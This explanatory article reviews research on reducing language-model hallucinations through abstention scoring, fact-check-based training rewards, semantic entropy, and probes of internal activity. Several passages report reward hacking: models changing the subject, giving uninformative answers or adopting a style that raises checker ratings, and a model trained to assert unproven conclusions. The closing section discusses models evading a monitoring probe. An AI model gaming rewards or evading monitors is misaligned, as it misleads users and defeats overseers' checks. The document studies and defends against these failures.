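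The hallucination rate can also make a knowledgeable model look worse. A model that gets 12 questions in 100 wrong has a rate of 57% if it gets 79 right, but only 24% if it gets 50 right. This affects Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models, in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100%, counts for another 5%.

Including the test in a general ranking is a step towards what Kalai and colleagues proposed, but these weights can lower a model's score for a right answer. Fable 5.2's figures correspond to about 2,370 right answers, 360 wrong ones and 270 partial answers or abstentions. If it correctly answered one question on which it had abstained, its accuracy would rise by 0.033 percentage points, which would add 0.0033 points to the index. But its hallucination rate would rise from 360/630 to 360/629, or by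 0.09 percentage points, which would subtract about 0.0045 points. The index would therefore fall slightly, a flaw the net score does not have.

### Using the score as a training reward

Developers can also use three-way scoring during training. In *TruthRL* (2025, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026), Wei, Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they also trained models with a two-way reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

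The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, the two-way reward gives both −1, so training favors neither. The three-way reward gives them 0 and −1, so the abstention is above average and becomes more likely. If the group contains one right answer and one abstention, the abstention is below average and becomes less likely. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it keeps getting wrong and to answer those it can get right.

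Wei and colleagues trained two small models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives the average percentages of right and wrong answers across all four.

| Model | Before: right / wrong | Two-way reward: right / wrong | Three-way reward: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with retrieval | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
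| Llama 3.1 8B, without | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with retrieval | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, without | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |

The three-way reward reduced wrong answers by 61% to 79%. The two-way reward nearly eliminated abstention and increased wrong answers in three of the four cases. This is better evidence for Kalai and colleagues' argument than the comparison of OpenAI's models, because here only the reward differed.

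However, models trained with the three-way reward answered correctly 6–10 percentage points less often than those trained with the two-way reward. Only Llama with retrieval was more accurate than before training. On CRAG alone, its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6% and its wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%.

The model also seems to have learned when to abstain. On hard questions that almost no method got right, the three-way version of Llama abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong 15.5% of the time, while the two-way version was wrong nearly every time. A language model decided which answers were right, but the choice of judge made little difference, as the share of wrong answers on CRAG ranged only from 18.2% to 20.2% across three judges. Both trained models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may respond differently.

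### Whether users would accept it

Even if better tests gave developers a reason to train models to say "I don't know", a company might avoid doing so if it expected users to leave for a chatbot that always answers. Neither Kalai and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues measured how users react to abstention, so the size of this risk is unknown.

How often a model would say "I don't know" depends on how much it knows. The SimpleQA results suggest that a small model might have to abstain on half of the difficult questions. But Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions on the older version of AA-Omniscience, so a strong model could abstain more than it does now and still answer most expert-level questions.

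A model that abstains can still give the user partial information. If it does not know an exact birthday, it may be able to say that the birthday is in autumn. The grading instructions for AA-Omniscience include an example in which a model answers that it does not know who proposed a thought experiment, then suggests two philosophers, one of them correct. The grader should mark this answer as not attempted, so the model loses no points for the suggestions. A user who wants a best guess could ask for one, which amounts to setting the threshold to zero.

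In its announcement of the *AA-Omniscience* test (2025), Artificial Analysis argues that models should never make up facts, but that attempts that might fail can be useful in coding. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, so a failed attempt may waste only a few minutes. This weakens the case for penalizing wrong answers heavily on SWE-bench, although a wrong repair that passed the programmer's checks could be expensive.

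### Choosing the threshold

The test questions alone don't determine the right threshold. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which varies too much between uses for a general test to capture. But they argue that even an arbitrary or random threshold allows fair grading if the instructions state it, because every model can adjust to it.

The objection has more force when a test applies a penalty without stating it, as AA-Omniscience does. If a wrong answer lost three points instead of one, Fable 5.2's published results would give it a score of 79 − 3 × 12 = 43. Gemini 4 Carbon would beat that if its accuracy were above about 49%. With a nine-point penalty, Fable would score −29, worse than a model that never answered. Both models might abstain more if the test stated the penalty, so these figures don't predict their scores on such a test,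 but they do show that Fable's lead depends partly on the one-point penalty. Reporting results at several stated thresholds would let a hospital and a quiz writer each use the result that fits their needs.

### Abstaining too much

A model can also avoid errors by answering very few questions. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that refused every question would have scored zero on their test and ranked fourth out of 36, though even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty to half a point, which would lower the threshold for answering to one-third. Refusing every question is also a poor strategy for a leading model today because scores are now higher.

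The danger is more serious in training. Wei and colleagues compared their three-way reward with R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to any question it got wrong in all 256 attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the original Llama model solved 83.0%. After R-Tuning on CRAG's factual questions, it abstained on 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%. The model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

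A model can abstain on nearly every question and still get the higher net score. Without retrieval, R-Tuning slightly outscored the three-way reward for Qwen on two of the four sets of questions. On one of them, MuSiQue, it got 1.4% of the questions right and 2.1% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Test results should therefore include the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions along with the net score.

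Developers can control how often a model abstains by changing the reward for abstaining. Wei and colleagues tested three values of this reward with Llama on CRAG, with retrieval. With rewards of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, each value implies a confidence level above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
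|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% removed 7.5 percentage points of wrong answers and only 1.1 of right ones. Raising it to 75% removed another 3.6 points of wrong answers but also 6.1 of right ones. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 strikes the best balance, but the score they used to compare the three models has the same 50% threshold as that reward. If the score gave half a point for abstaining, the model trained with the 0.5 reward would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. A medical service might reasonably choose that model, even though it gives fewer right answers.

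## Training models on the results of fact-checking

TruthRL's three-way reward suits questions with one short answer. For a long answer, a developer has to fact-check the text and turn the result into a score. Researchers worked on this problem partly because using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning seemed to make models less factual.

### Reasoning training and false statements

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared six pairs of models in which only one of each pair had been trained to reason at length. The reasoning models did worse on three tests. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, DeepSeek-V3 answered 53.0% truthfully and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered 45.2% truthfully. On HaluEval, where a model picks the correct one of two answers, DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.8%.

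These results probably overstate the effect of reinforcement learning. Four of the six reasoning models had only been fine-tuned on text that R1 wrote. One of them scored 11.6% on HaluEval, where guessing would give about 50%, so it may often have failed to give a usable answer. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 also beat the company's GPT-4o on all three tests. But in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a study from Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in long answers, where the share of true claims was 10 percentage points lower for R1 than for V3. They suspect that developers had focused reasoning training on math and code and neglected facts.

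Li and Ng read through 200 questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to a false step in R1's reasoning. They blame rewards that depend only on the final answer. Suppose a model gets a hard question right in 1% of its attempts. The other 99% get no reward, so training consists of long stretches without a signal and occasional large updates. If p is the chance of a right answer, the variance of the updates relative to the square of their average is (1 − p)/p, which is 99 at p = 1% and 1 at p = 50%. To find the rare right answers, the model also has to keep producing varied output, some of it fabricated. And if it settles on one wrong answer, it never gets a reward and nothing pushes it towards another answer. Of these effects, only the need for varied output would create new errors, while the others explain why existing errors persist.

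Their remedy, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), scores the reasoning as well as the answer. A checking model compares each sentence of the reasoning with a relevant passage from Wikipedia and gives it 1 if the passage supports it, −1 if the passage contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The reward is:

reward = (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0) + average sentence score

A right answer with nine supported sentences and one contradicted sentence receives a reward of 1 + 8/10 = 1.8. Ordinary GRPO, the algorithm also used for TruthRL, would make every sentence of an above-average response more likely. FSPO makes the contradicted sentence less likely, and it makes supported sentences more likely even in a below-average response.

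Li and Ng used FSPO to train models on 2,000 questions that require combining several facts and 8,000 math problems. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval, from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 35.7% to 75.5% on a set of math problems. The math problems in the training data probably account for much of the gain in math, but FSPO also beat ordinary GRPO on HaluEval and on math when both used the same data.

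*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) argues that existing methods, including FSPO with its averaged scores, do not penalize false steps precisely. In the example above, one false sentence removes only 0.2 of a possible 2 points, although FSPO's sentence-by-sentence adjustment partly makes up for this. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) criticizes FSPO, TruthRL and similar methods for depending largely on outside knowledge to detect errors. FSPO needs a suitable passage for every factual training question, while rewards based on a model's internal signals would not.

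### Precision without relevance

Meta's researchers wanted a reward for open-ended questions, which have no single right answer. They used VeriScore, a program that checks each atomic claim in an answer against evidence from a web search. VeriScore originally took about two minutes per answer, but the researchers cut this to under five seconds by running the checks in parallel, which made it fast enough to score answers during training.

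Rewarding a model only for factual precision encourages reward hacking. The model can score well by keeping only its safest claims or by changing the subject. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision but contained almost no information about Wildes.

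Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore combined three terms:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μR

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, so the first term is close to factual precision. The second term rewards detail, with diminishing returns. R is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights given to detail and relevance. Llama 3.1 8B was trained with several versions of this reward, and the results were averaged over six tests. For the win rate, GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's.

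| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

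In these runs, rewarding precision alone increased the number of true claims in the answers, but some of the claims had little to do with the question. Rewarding detail made this worse, because the model added general statements that were true but irrelevant. The relevance term fixed the problem but lowered precision by 1.6 points. The researchers chose the version with precision and relevance as their main model, so its 23% gain in supported claims came without any reward for detail.

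Answers did become less detailed when the researchers fine-tuned the model on its own most precise answers, and the number of supported claims fell to 17.5. They then trained that version on pairs of more and less precise answers. Precision reached 67.8%, almost the same as with reinforcement learning, but the win rate was only 37.8%.

### An all-or-nothing reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) replaced the sliding scale with a binary retrieval-augmented reward. A program retrieves passages related to the answer, and a language model checks whether the answer contradicts them. The reward is 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise.

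The two rewards can rank the same answers in opposite orders. Suppose a user asks for the history of insulin. A long answer makes 20 claims, of which 18 are true and two contradict the evidence, and the judge prefers it to the original model's answer. A short answer makes four claims, all true, and the judge does not prefer it. With λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 and natural logarithms, the scores are:

| | Long answer | Short answer |
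|---|---|---|
| Precision term | 18/21 = 0.857 | 4/5 = 0.800 |
| Detail term | 0.01 × ln 19 = 0.029 | 0.01 × ln 5 = 0.016 |
| Relevance term | 0.1 | 0 |
| Meta's combined reward | 0.987 | 0.816 |
| Binary reward | 0 | 1 |

An all-or-nothing reward may be harder to hack because a model cannot make up for errors by adding true claims. If an answer has seven true claims and three false ones, adding 20 trivial truths raises its precision from 70% to 90%, but its binary reward stays at zero until all three errors are gone. Changes of style that might raise a score from 7 to 8 out of 10 also have less effect when the checker only looks for contradictions.

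However, the reward still favors short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with five claims has a 77% chance of being free of errors, and one with 20 claims only 36%. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets a reward of 1, the same as a right answer, whereas TruthRL gives a right answer a higher reward. The main restraint is a separate penalty for drifting from the original model. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set this penalty too low, the model learned to get the reward by giving short, uninformative answers. The reward also doesn't penalize an invented claim if none of the retrieved passages mentions the matter.

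With a suitable penalty, the method reduced Qwen3-8B's share of incorrect claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, a reported relative reduction of 39.3%. A reward based on VeriScore reduced it to 40.6%. In biographies, the model mostly removed errors, as the number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

On short questions, wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, largely because the model abstained more. It abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When told to guess, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not forgotten the facts.

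The model's average score on ten tests of other skills rose from 61.6 to 62.2. Its score on a set of reasoning problems rose from 62.4 to 66.4, but its score for following precise instructions fell from 87.2 to 85.2. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to open-ended requests, its score fell from 54.7 to 53.9, while training with the VeriScore reward lowered the score to 42.2. That reward appears to have lacked Meta's relevance term, so the comparison may not apply to Meta's full method. The researchers planned to stop training if any of these scores fell by more than 10%, which helped protect the measured skills.

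The design's benefit seems to require both a binary score and a check of the answer as a whole. In tests of alternatives, turning VeriScore into a pass or fail score at 50% precision still hurt the quality of answers, and so did rewarding the percentage of claims that nothing contradicted. When the reward was a factuality rating from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in a style that the checker rated more highly.

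A later comparison, *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), was less favorable. It trained models with the binary reward and the VeriScore reward, then graded them with a score that combines factual precision with the number of supported claims, up to a target. The binary reward raised Qwen3-8B's score only from 65.63 to 65.76, and the VeriScore reward lowered it to 65.16, though both added more than six points to Llama 3.1 8B. On biographies, the binary reward raised Qwen3-8B's score from 39.90 to 40.05. The score should have risen much more if errors had fallen sharply while the number of true claims held steady, as Chen, Asai and colleagues found. Differences in training data or settings may explain the gap, but the binary reward's benefit for Qwen models is less certain than the first results suggested.

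### Correcting preference data

Reinforcement learning with fact-checks takes a lot of computation because a program has to check new answers throughout training. Checking a fixed set of answers once takes less. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. But if a rater prefers a fluent sentence that calls Sydney the capital of Australia over the one-word answer "Canberra", DPO trains the model to make that error.

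In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) label each answer in their preference pairs as factual or hallucinated. Their method, F-DPO, swaps the preferred and rejected answers if only the rejected one is factual. Whenever only one answer in a pair is factual, F-DPO also requires the model to favor it by an extra margin. They trained seven open models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on 45,000 pairs.

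F-DPO, a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), cut Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from 42.4% to 8.4%, while plain DPO cut it only to 30.2%. The rate is the share of answers that a judge rated below 5 out of 10 for factuality. F-DPO improved six of the seven models but raised Gemma-2-2B's rate from 9.8% to 11.6%. Plain DPO made five of the seven worse than before training.

GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and judged the results, so a model could have scored well by learning GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. But its ratings correlated strongly with human ratings on a sample (r = 0.8). The largest Qwen model also improved from 50.0% to 58.5% on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, where the correct answers are fixed in advance.

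### Confidence for each claim

Several groups in 2026 tried to remove doubtful claims from an answer without losing the rest. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, have a model list its claims and give each a confidence, such as 0.3 for a date it cannot confirm. Their method, CURE, first teaches Llama 3.1 8B this format. It then shows the model pairs of outputs with the same claims but different confidences, and trains it to prefer the version whose confidences match the fact-check. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the claims themselves:

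reward = sum over all claims of (z − 0.6)

Here z is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so a true claim earns 0.4 points and a false one loses 0.6. Adding a claim raises the expected score only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. This applies the trade-off in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule to single claims. The long answer about insulin would earn 18 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = 6.0 points and the short one 1.6, so the scoring favors longer answers as long as the added claims are fairly likely to be true. Liu and Wang found that rewarding confidence and accuracy together led the model to claim high confidence in everything, so they shield the confidence figures from the final stage of training. When the model answers a user, the developer can set a confidence threshold and drop every claim below it.

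CURE raised the share of true claims from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact, a test of detailed answers on many topics, and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. Liu and Wang compare these results with 79.4% and 47.1% for Meta's method. The comparison does not show that CURE is better, because those figures match the ones in Meta's paper, where the original Llama model started much lower, at 60.0% and 25.9%. Meta's method gained more than CURE on LongFact (19.4 points against 15.7) and about the same on biographies (21.2 against 20.2).

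The confidence figures are only moderately informative. On FactBench, a test drawn from real chatbot requests, a true claim received a higher confidence than a false one 66.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Calibration got worse on biographies, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 12.4 to 18.9 points.

Luo and colleagues' method, calibration-aware generation, uses similar labels without reinforcement learning. VeriScore checks each step of a model's reasoning, and a program labels the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to remove or tone down whatever came from unreliable steps, adding nothing new. Training on these examples teaches the model to label its own reasoning and to answer from the reliable parts. The model can still explore doubtful ideas while reasoning, as long as it does not present them as fact.

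This training raised the combined score of Llama 3.1 8B from 61.51 to 71.79 and that of Qwen3-14B from 67.49 to 73.05. Qwen3-8B rose from 65.63 to 69.11, then to 70.63 after further training to imitate the larger model. A different method, which made Qwen3-8B decline to answer whole questions, cut its score to 30.24 because it discarded true claims along with false ones.

Answers from the trained Qwen models were 56–63% shorter. Luo and colleagues count this as a gain in efficiency, since Qwen3-8B took 37% less time per response. But their score does not count supported claims beyond the median number for each kind of question, so it does not measure the loss of detail above that level, which a student who wanted a thorough account might notice.

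### Checklists for a complete answer

A reward can also specify what a good answer should contain. The group that trained MiMo-7B to make fewer false claims took this approach after finding how much strict rewards leave out. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, had two language models write a checklist, or rubric, for each question, with required and optional points. A third model merged the two lists. Coverage is 0.8 times the share of required points that an answer includes, and optional points add up to 0.2 once all the required ones are there. The full reward is:

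reward = 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R

G is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise, C is coverage, and R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. They compared this reward with G alone. G is stricter than the binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues because a sentence fails if it merely lacks support. Each cell in the table gives the result for Qwen3-4B and then for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output.

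| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Claims per answer | Wins in creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% / 20.6% | 45.9% / 36.4% | 16.0 / 19.4 | 20.8% / 4.6% |
| Support only | 41.2% / 51.2% | 33.4% / 16.3% | 11.7 / 8.6 | 10.8% / 1.6% |
| Checklist only | 9.7% / 14.9% | 54.6% / 52.8% | 36.0 / 34.5 | 37.6% / 5.6% |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 27.3% / 38.2% | 49.9% / 46.1% | 24.9 / 17.8 | 29.2% / 5.8% |

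Rewarding models only for how well their answers were supported roughly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers left out more of what users needed. Coverage fell on all four tests for the Llama model and on two for Qwen. Early in training, the Llama model's answers shrank so fast that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones. Creative writing also got worse, although the training did not target it.

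The combined reward improved every measure in the table except the Llama model's number of claims, though it lost part of the gain in support. The insulin answers illustrate this compromise. If the checklist has ten required points, of which the long answer covers nine and the short one three, the long answer earns 0 + 0.4 × 0.72 + 0.1 = 0.388 and the short one 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.596. The short answer still scores higher, but by much less than under the binary reward. If the long answer corrected its two errors, it would earn 0.888. When all the model's attempts contain an error, an all-or-nothing reward scores them equally, but the checklist still gives the model something to learn from.

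### Judges, model sizes and disputed questions

Language models did nearly all the fact-checking in these experiments, and their scores can differ widely. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores of two judges. When the original Qwen3-4B wrote biographies with a source document, one judge scored coverage at 82.4% and the other at 36.0%. Differences of a few points between methods therefore mean little. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models for training and for the final evaluation, which makes it less likely that their model only learned to score well with one checker. But they did no human validation, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer.

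These teams trained only open models with at most 14 billion parameters. A larger model stores more facts, so it may have fewer doubtful claims to remove and lose less detail when it removes them. It may also be better at exploiting flaws in a reward. None of the experiments tested either possibility on a leading commercial model.

The test questions mostly concern people, places and other encyclopedia subjects. The main exception is GPQA, a science test whose questions have settled answers. On GPQA, the binary reward cut Qwen3-8B's wrong answers from 50.0% to 28.3%. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their labels reflect broadly accepted knowledge, do not account for truths that are ambiguous or still changing, and may favor dominant sources.

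On an open question, such as how life began, these rewards could teach a model to give vague or one-sided answers. If one retrieved page favors deep-sea vents and another favors ponds on land, a binary check might fail any answer that commits to either and pass one that says almost nothing. VeriScore might give full marks to an answer that presents only the vent hypothesis, if it finds a page supporting each claim. A checklist could instead require an answer to cover both hypotheses and the evidence for each, but the tests of these checklists covered documents, biographies and general questions, not scientific disputes.

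## Reading a model's own signs of uncertainty

A model's internal activity often differs between reliable and unreliable claims, even when it states both with equal confidence. This difference may help identify unreliable claims using fewer resources than outside fact-checks.

A model's internal signal of the right answer can survive training that makes its stated answers less truthful. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. They deliberately rewarded the model for answering "derivable" without a valid proof, and in some runs it began to give that answer on most puzzles where the answer was false. A probe fitted before this training could still read the right answer from the model's internal activity. The answers to these puzzles follow from the prompt, so the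 result doesn't show that models carry an equally clear signal about facts in the world.

### Semantic entropy

One way to detect a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and measure how much the meaning of its answers varies. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used this method, which requires no access to the model's internals, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They compared meanings rather than exact words because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing.

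The method first samples several answers, ten in most of the experiments. A language model then sorts them into groups, placing two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Finally, a program computes the entropy of the groups:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first group, p₂ that of the second, and so on. In the simplest version, these are just the shares of the sampled answers in each group. The entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more groups. Farquhar and colleagues print three sampled answers from Llama 2 Chat 70B to each of these questions:

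| Question | Sampled answers | Group shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of which European country is fado the national music? | Portugal, three times | 1 | 0 |
| What is the function of the stard10 protein? | Three different functions | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| When did BSkyB's digital service launch? | 1998 once, 1 October 1998 twice | 1/3, 2/3 | 0.64 |

The method rightly trusts the answer about fado and flags the one about the protein. It wrongly flags the launch date because "1 October 1998" implies "1998" but not the reverse, so it puts the two answers in different groups. It can also group together answers that differ in meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post about the method by the Oxford group OATML, describes a case where the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question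 about what encephalitis inflames.

AUROC, a standard measure of such a detector, is the chance that it ranks a random correct answer as more certain than a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings. A simple probe that predicted errors from the model's final internal state averaged 0.687. The probe did worse when the questions differed from its training examples, whereas semantic entropy needs no training examples.

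Long answers need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and then sampled new answers to those questions. Measuring the semantic entropy of these answers detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

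The method detects only what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change with random details of the run. Suppose a model has learned biology only from textbooks printed in 1940. Asked ten times for the number of human chromosomes, it gives the wrong answer "48" every time. All ten answers fall into one group, so the entropy is 0, the same as for the correct answer about fado. The method misses common misconceptions in the training text and systematic errors of reasoning for the same reason. In an announcement by the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said that the most dangerous failures come when a system does something bad but is "confident and systematic".

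Semantic entropy also takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer, by OATML's estimate, because the system has to write several answers and compare them. *Researchers develop low-cost method to detect AI hallucinations*, from The Decoder, describes Semantic Entropy Probes, a method that some of the same researchers developed later. The probes need less computation because they estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal activity instead of sampling many answers. But a probe trained to imitate semantic entropy will tend to miss the same stable errors. Catching those requires a probe trained on claims that people have checked for accuracy.

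### Training probes on checked claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) built such probes for Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and then used some of them to train it. The researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. Gemma answered about 21,000 factual questions four times each. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted nearly 5 million claims from the answers and checked each one twice with web search. It found support for 65% of the claims and judged 23% unsupported. The rest had too little information to judge or got conflicting verdicts.

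The researchers trained four probes on Gemma's activity:

- a localization probe, which marks where each claim starts and ends;
- a classification probe, which estimates the probability that a claim is false;
- a correction probe, which estimates the probability that a correction fixes the error;
- a retraction probe, which estimates the probability that a retraction withdraws the right part of a claim.

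When the classification probe estimates at least a 70% probability that a claim is false, the system shows Gemma the claim in a separate prompt. It presents the answer as a student's work and prompts Gemma to maintain, retract or correct the flagged claim. Gemma did this poorly before training. Given claims that Gemini had classified as unsupported, it maintained 39% and tried to correct 48%, but only 15% of its corrections fixed the error without adding a new one. It retracted just 13%, although 69% of those retractions were right.

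Reinforcement learning then taught Gemma to respond better. For each flagged claim, the model wrote 32 responses, and the correction or retraction probe supplied the main part of the reward:

reward for a correction = c

reward for a retraction = 0.65 × (r − λ)

Here c and r are the probes' estimates, which the researchers limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the formula rewards it less. The deduction λ starts at zero and rises whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the responses. With an estimate of 0.8, the reward for a correction is 0.8. The reward for a retraction is 0.52 at first and 0.39 once λ has reached 0.2. The original Gemma also checks each response. An unreadable response gets −0.2, and a vague one gets 0.

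The probes were better than Gemma's own ratings at identifying good responses. In one test, the untrained model wrote up to 256 responses to each flagged claim, and the system chose one. Responses chosen without any scoring resolved 17% of the correctly flagged errors, compared with 22% when Gemma rated the responses from 1 to 10 and 34% when the probes scored them. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers used Gemma's ratings as the training reward, and the model hallucinated more than before.

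### What the 58% reduction consists of

Prasad and colleagues report that their full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Their detailed results, averaged over three training runs, show how the number of false claims per answer fell:

| Setup | False claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 |
| Trained Gemma, writing on its own | 15.8 |
| Trained Gemma, with corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 |
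| The same, not counting errors that the insertions resolved | 7.4 |

Training alone therefore accounts for only 10 of the 58 percentage points. Another 35 come from the insertions' effect on later text, as Gemma makes fewer false claims once its answer contains a correction. The last 13 come from resolved errors, minus the true claims that the insertions spoiled. A resolved error stays in the answer, followed by a phrase such as "actually, let me check that" and the correction.

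Even without reinforcement learning, attaching the probes to the original Gemma and inserting its own clumsy responses reduced hallucinations by about 31%. Fine-tuning Gemma on the graded corrections and retractions increased the reduction to 39%, although the researchers tested that version only once.

A model can also reduce its errors by making fewer claims, as happened in several experiments that based rewards on external fact-checks. Prasad and colleagues checked for this by counting entities, which are single checkable items such as dates, names or specific assertions. Answers contained an average of 63.4 entities after training, compared with 63.6 before. With insertions, the average fell to 59.1, so the full system did make Gemma's answers include slightly fewer claims. When Gemini compared answers from the trained and original models, it chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of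 the time. Scores on most standard tests barely changed, though the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

The probes also made training much cheaper. Computing rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818. Having Gemini search the web for each of the 9.8 million responses would have cost about $344,064 in search fees alone, or 90 times as much. Neither figure includes the labels used to train the reward probes. Gemini graded about 660,000 responses to produce those labels, which would cost about $23,000 at the same price per search. With that cost added to the probes, web search would still cost about 13 times as much for a single run, and later runs could reuse the probes.

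The system still misses many errors. With insertions on, the classification probe caught 56% of the trained model's false claims. Gemma corrected 22% of those, retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. Out of every 100 false claims, Gemma corrected about 12, retracted 20 and mishandled 24, and the probe missed the other 44.

Training also made Gemma worse at defending true claims. The probe wrongly flagged about one true claim per answer. The original model kept these claims 29–44% of the time, but the trained model almost never did, probably because the reward favors corrections and retractions but not maintaining a claim. In one answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the trained model first corrected a detail and later wrote that it was not familiar with any such case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written. About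 3% of answers had this problem.

Gemini supplied the training labels and also graded the results, so the probes could have learned some of its mistakes without the evaluation revealing them. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to limit this risk. Their test questions covered biography, medicine, law and citations, but not general science, which was part of the training set.

### Whether training defeats the probe

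A probe detects a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanied false claims when researchers fitted the probe. If training rewards the model for a low probe reading, the model can learn to make fewer false claims, or its internal activity can change so that the pattern disappears while the false claims remain. The second outcome would be a form of reward hacking and would make the probe useless as a monitor. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against such tools "the most forbidden technique" for this reason.

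Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The copy processed the trained model's text and the probes read the copy's activity, so changes inside the trained model could not affect the score unless they changed its text. The model could still learn phrases that produced misleading probe scores, but the checks for readable and specific responses made this harder. The classification probe, which does the flagging, was never part of the reward, so training did not directly reward the model for evading it.

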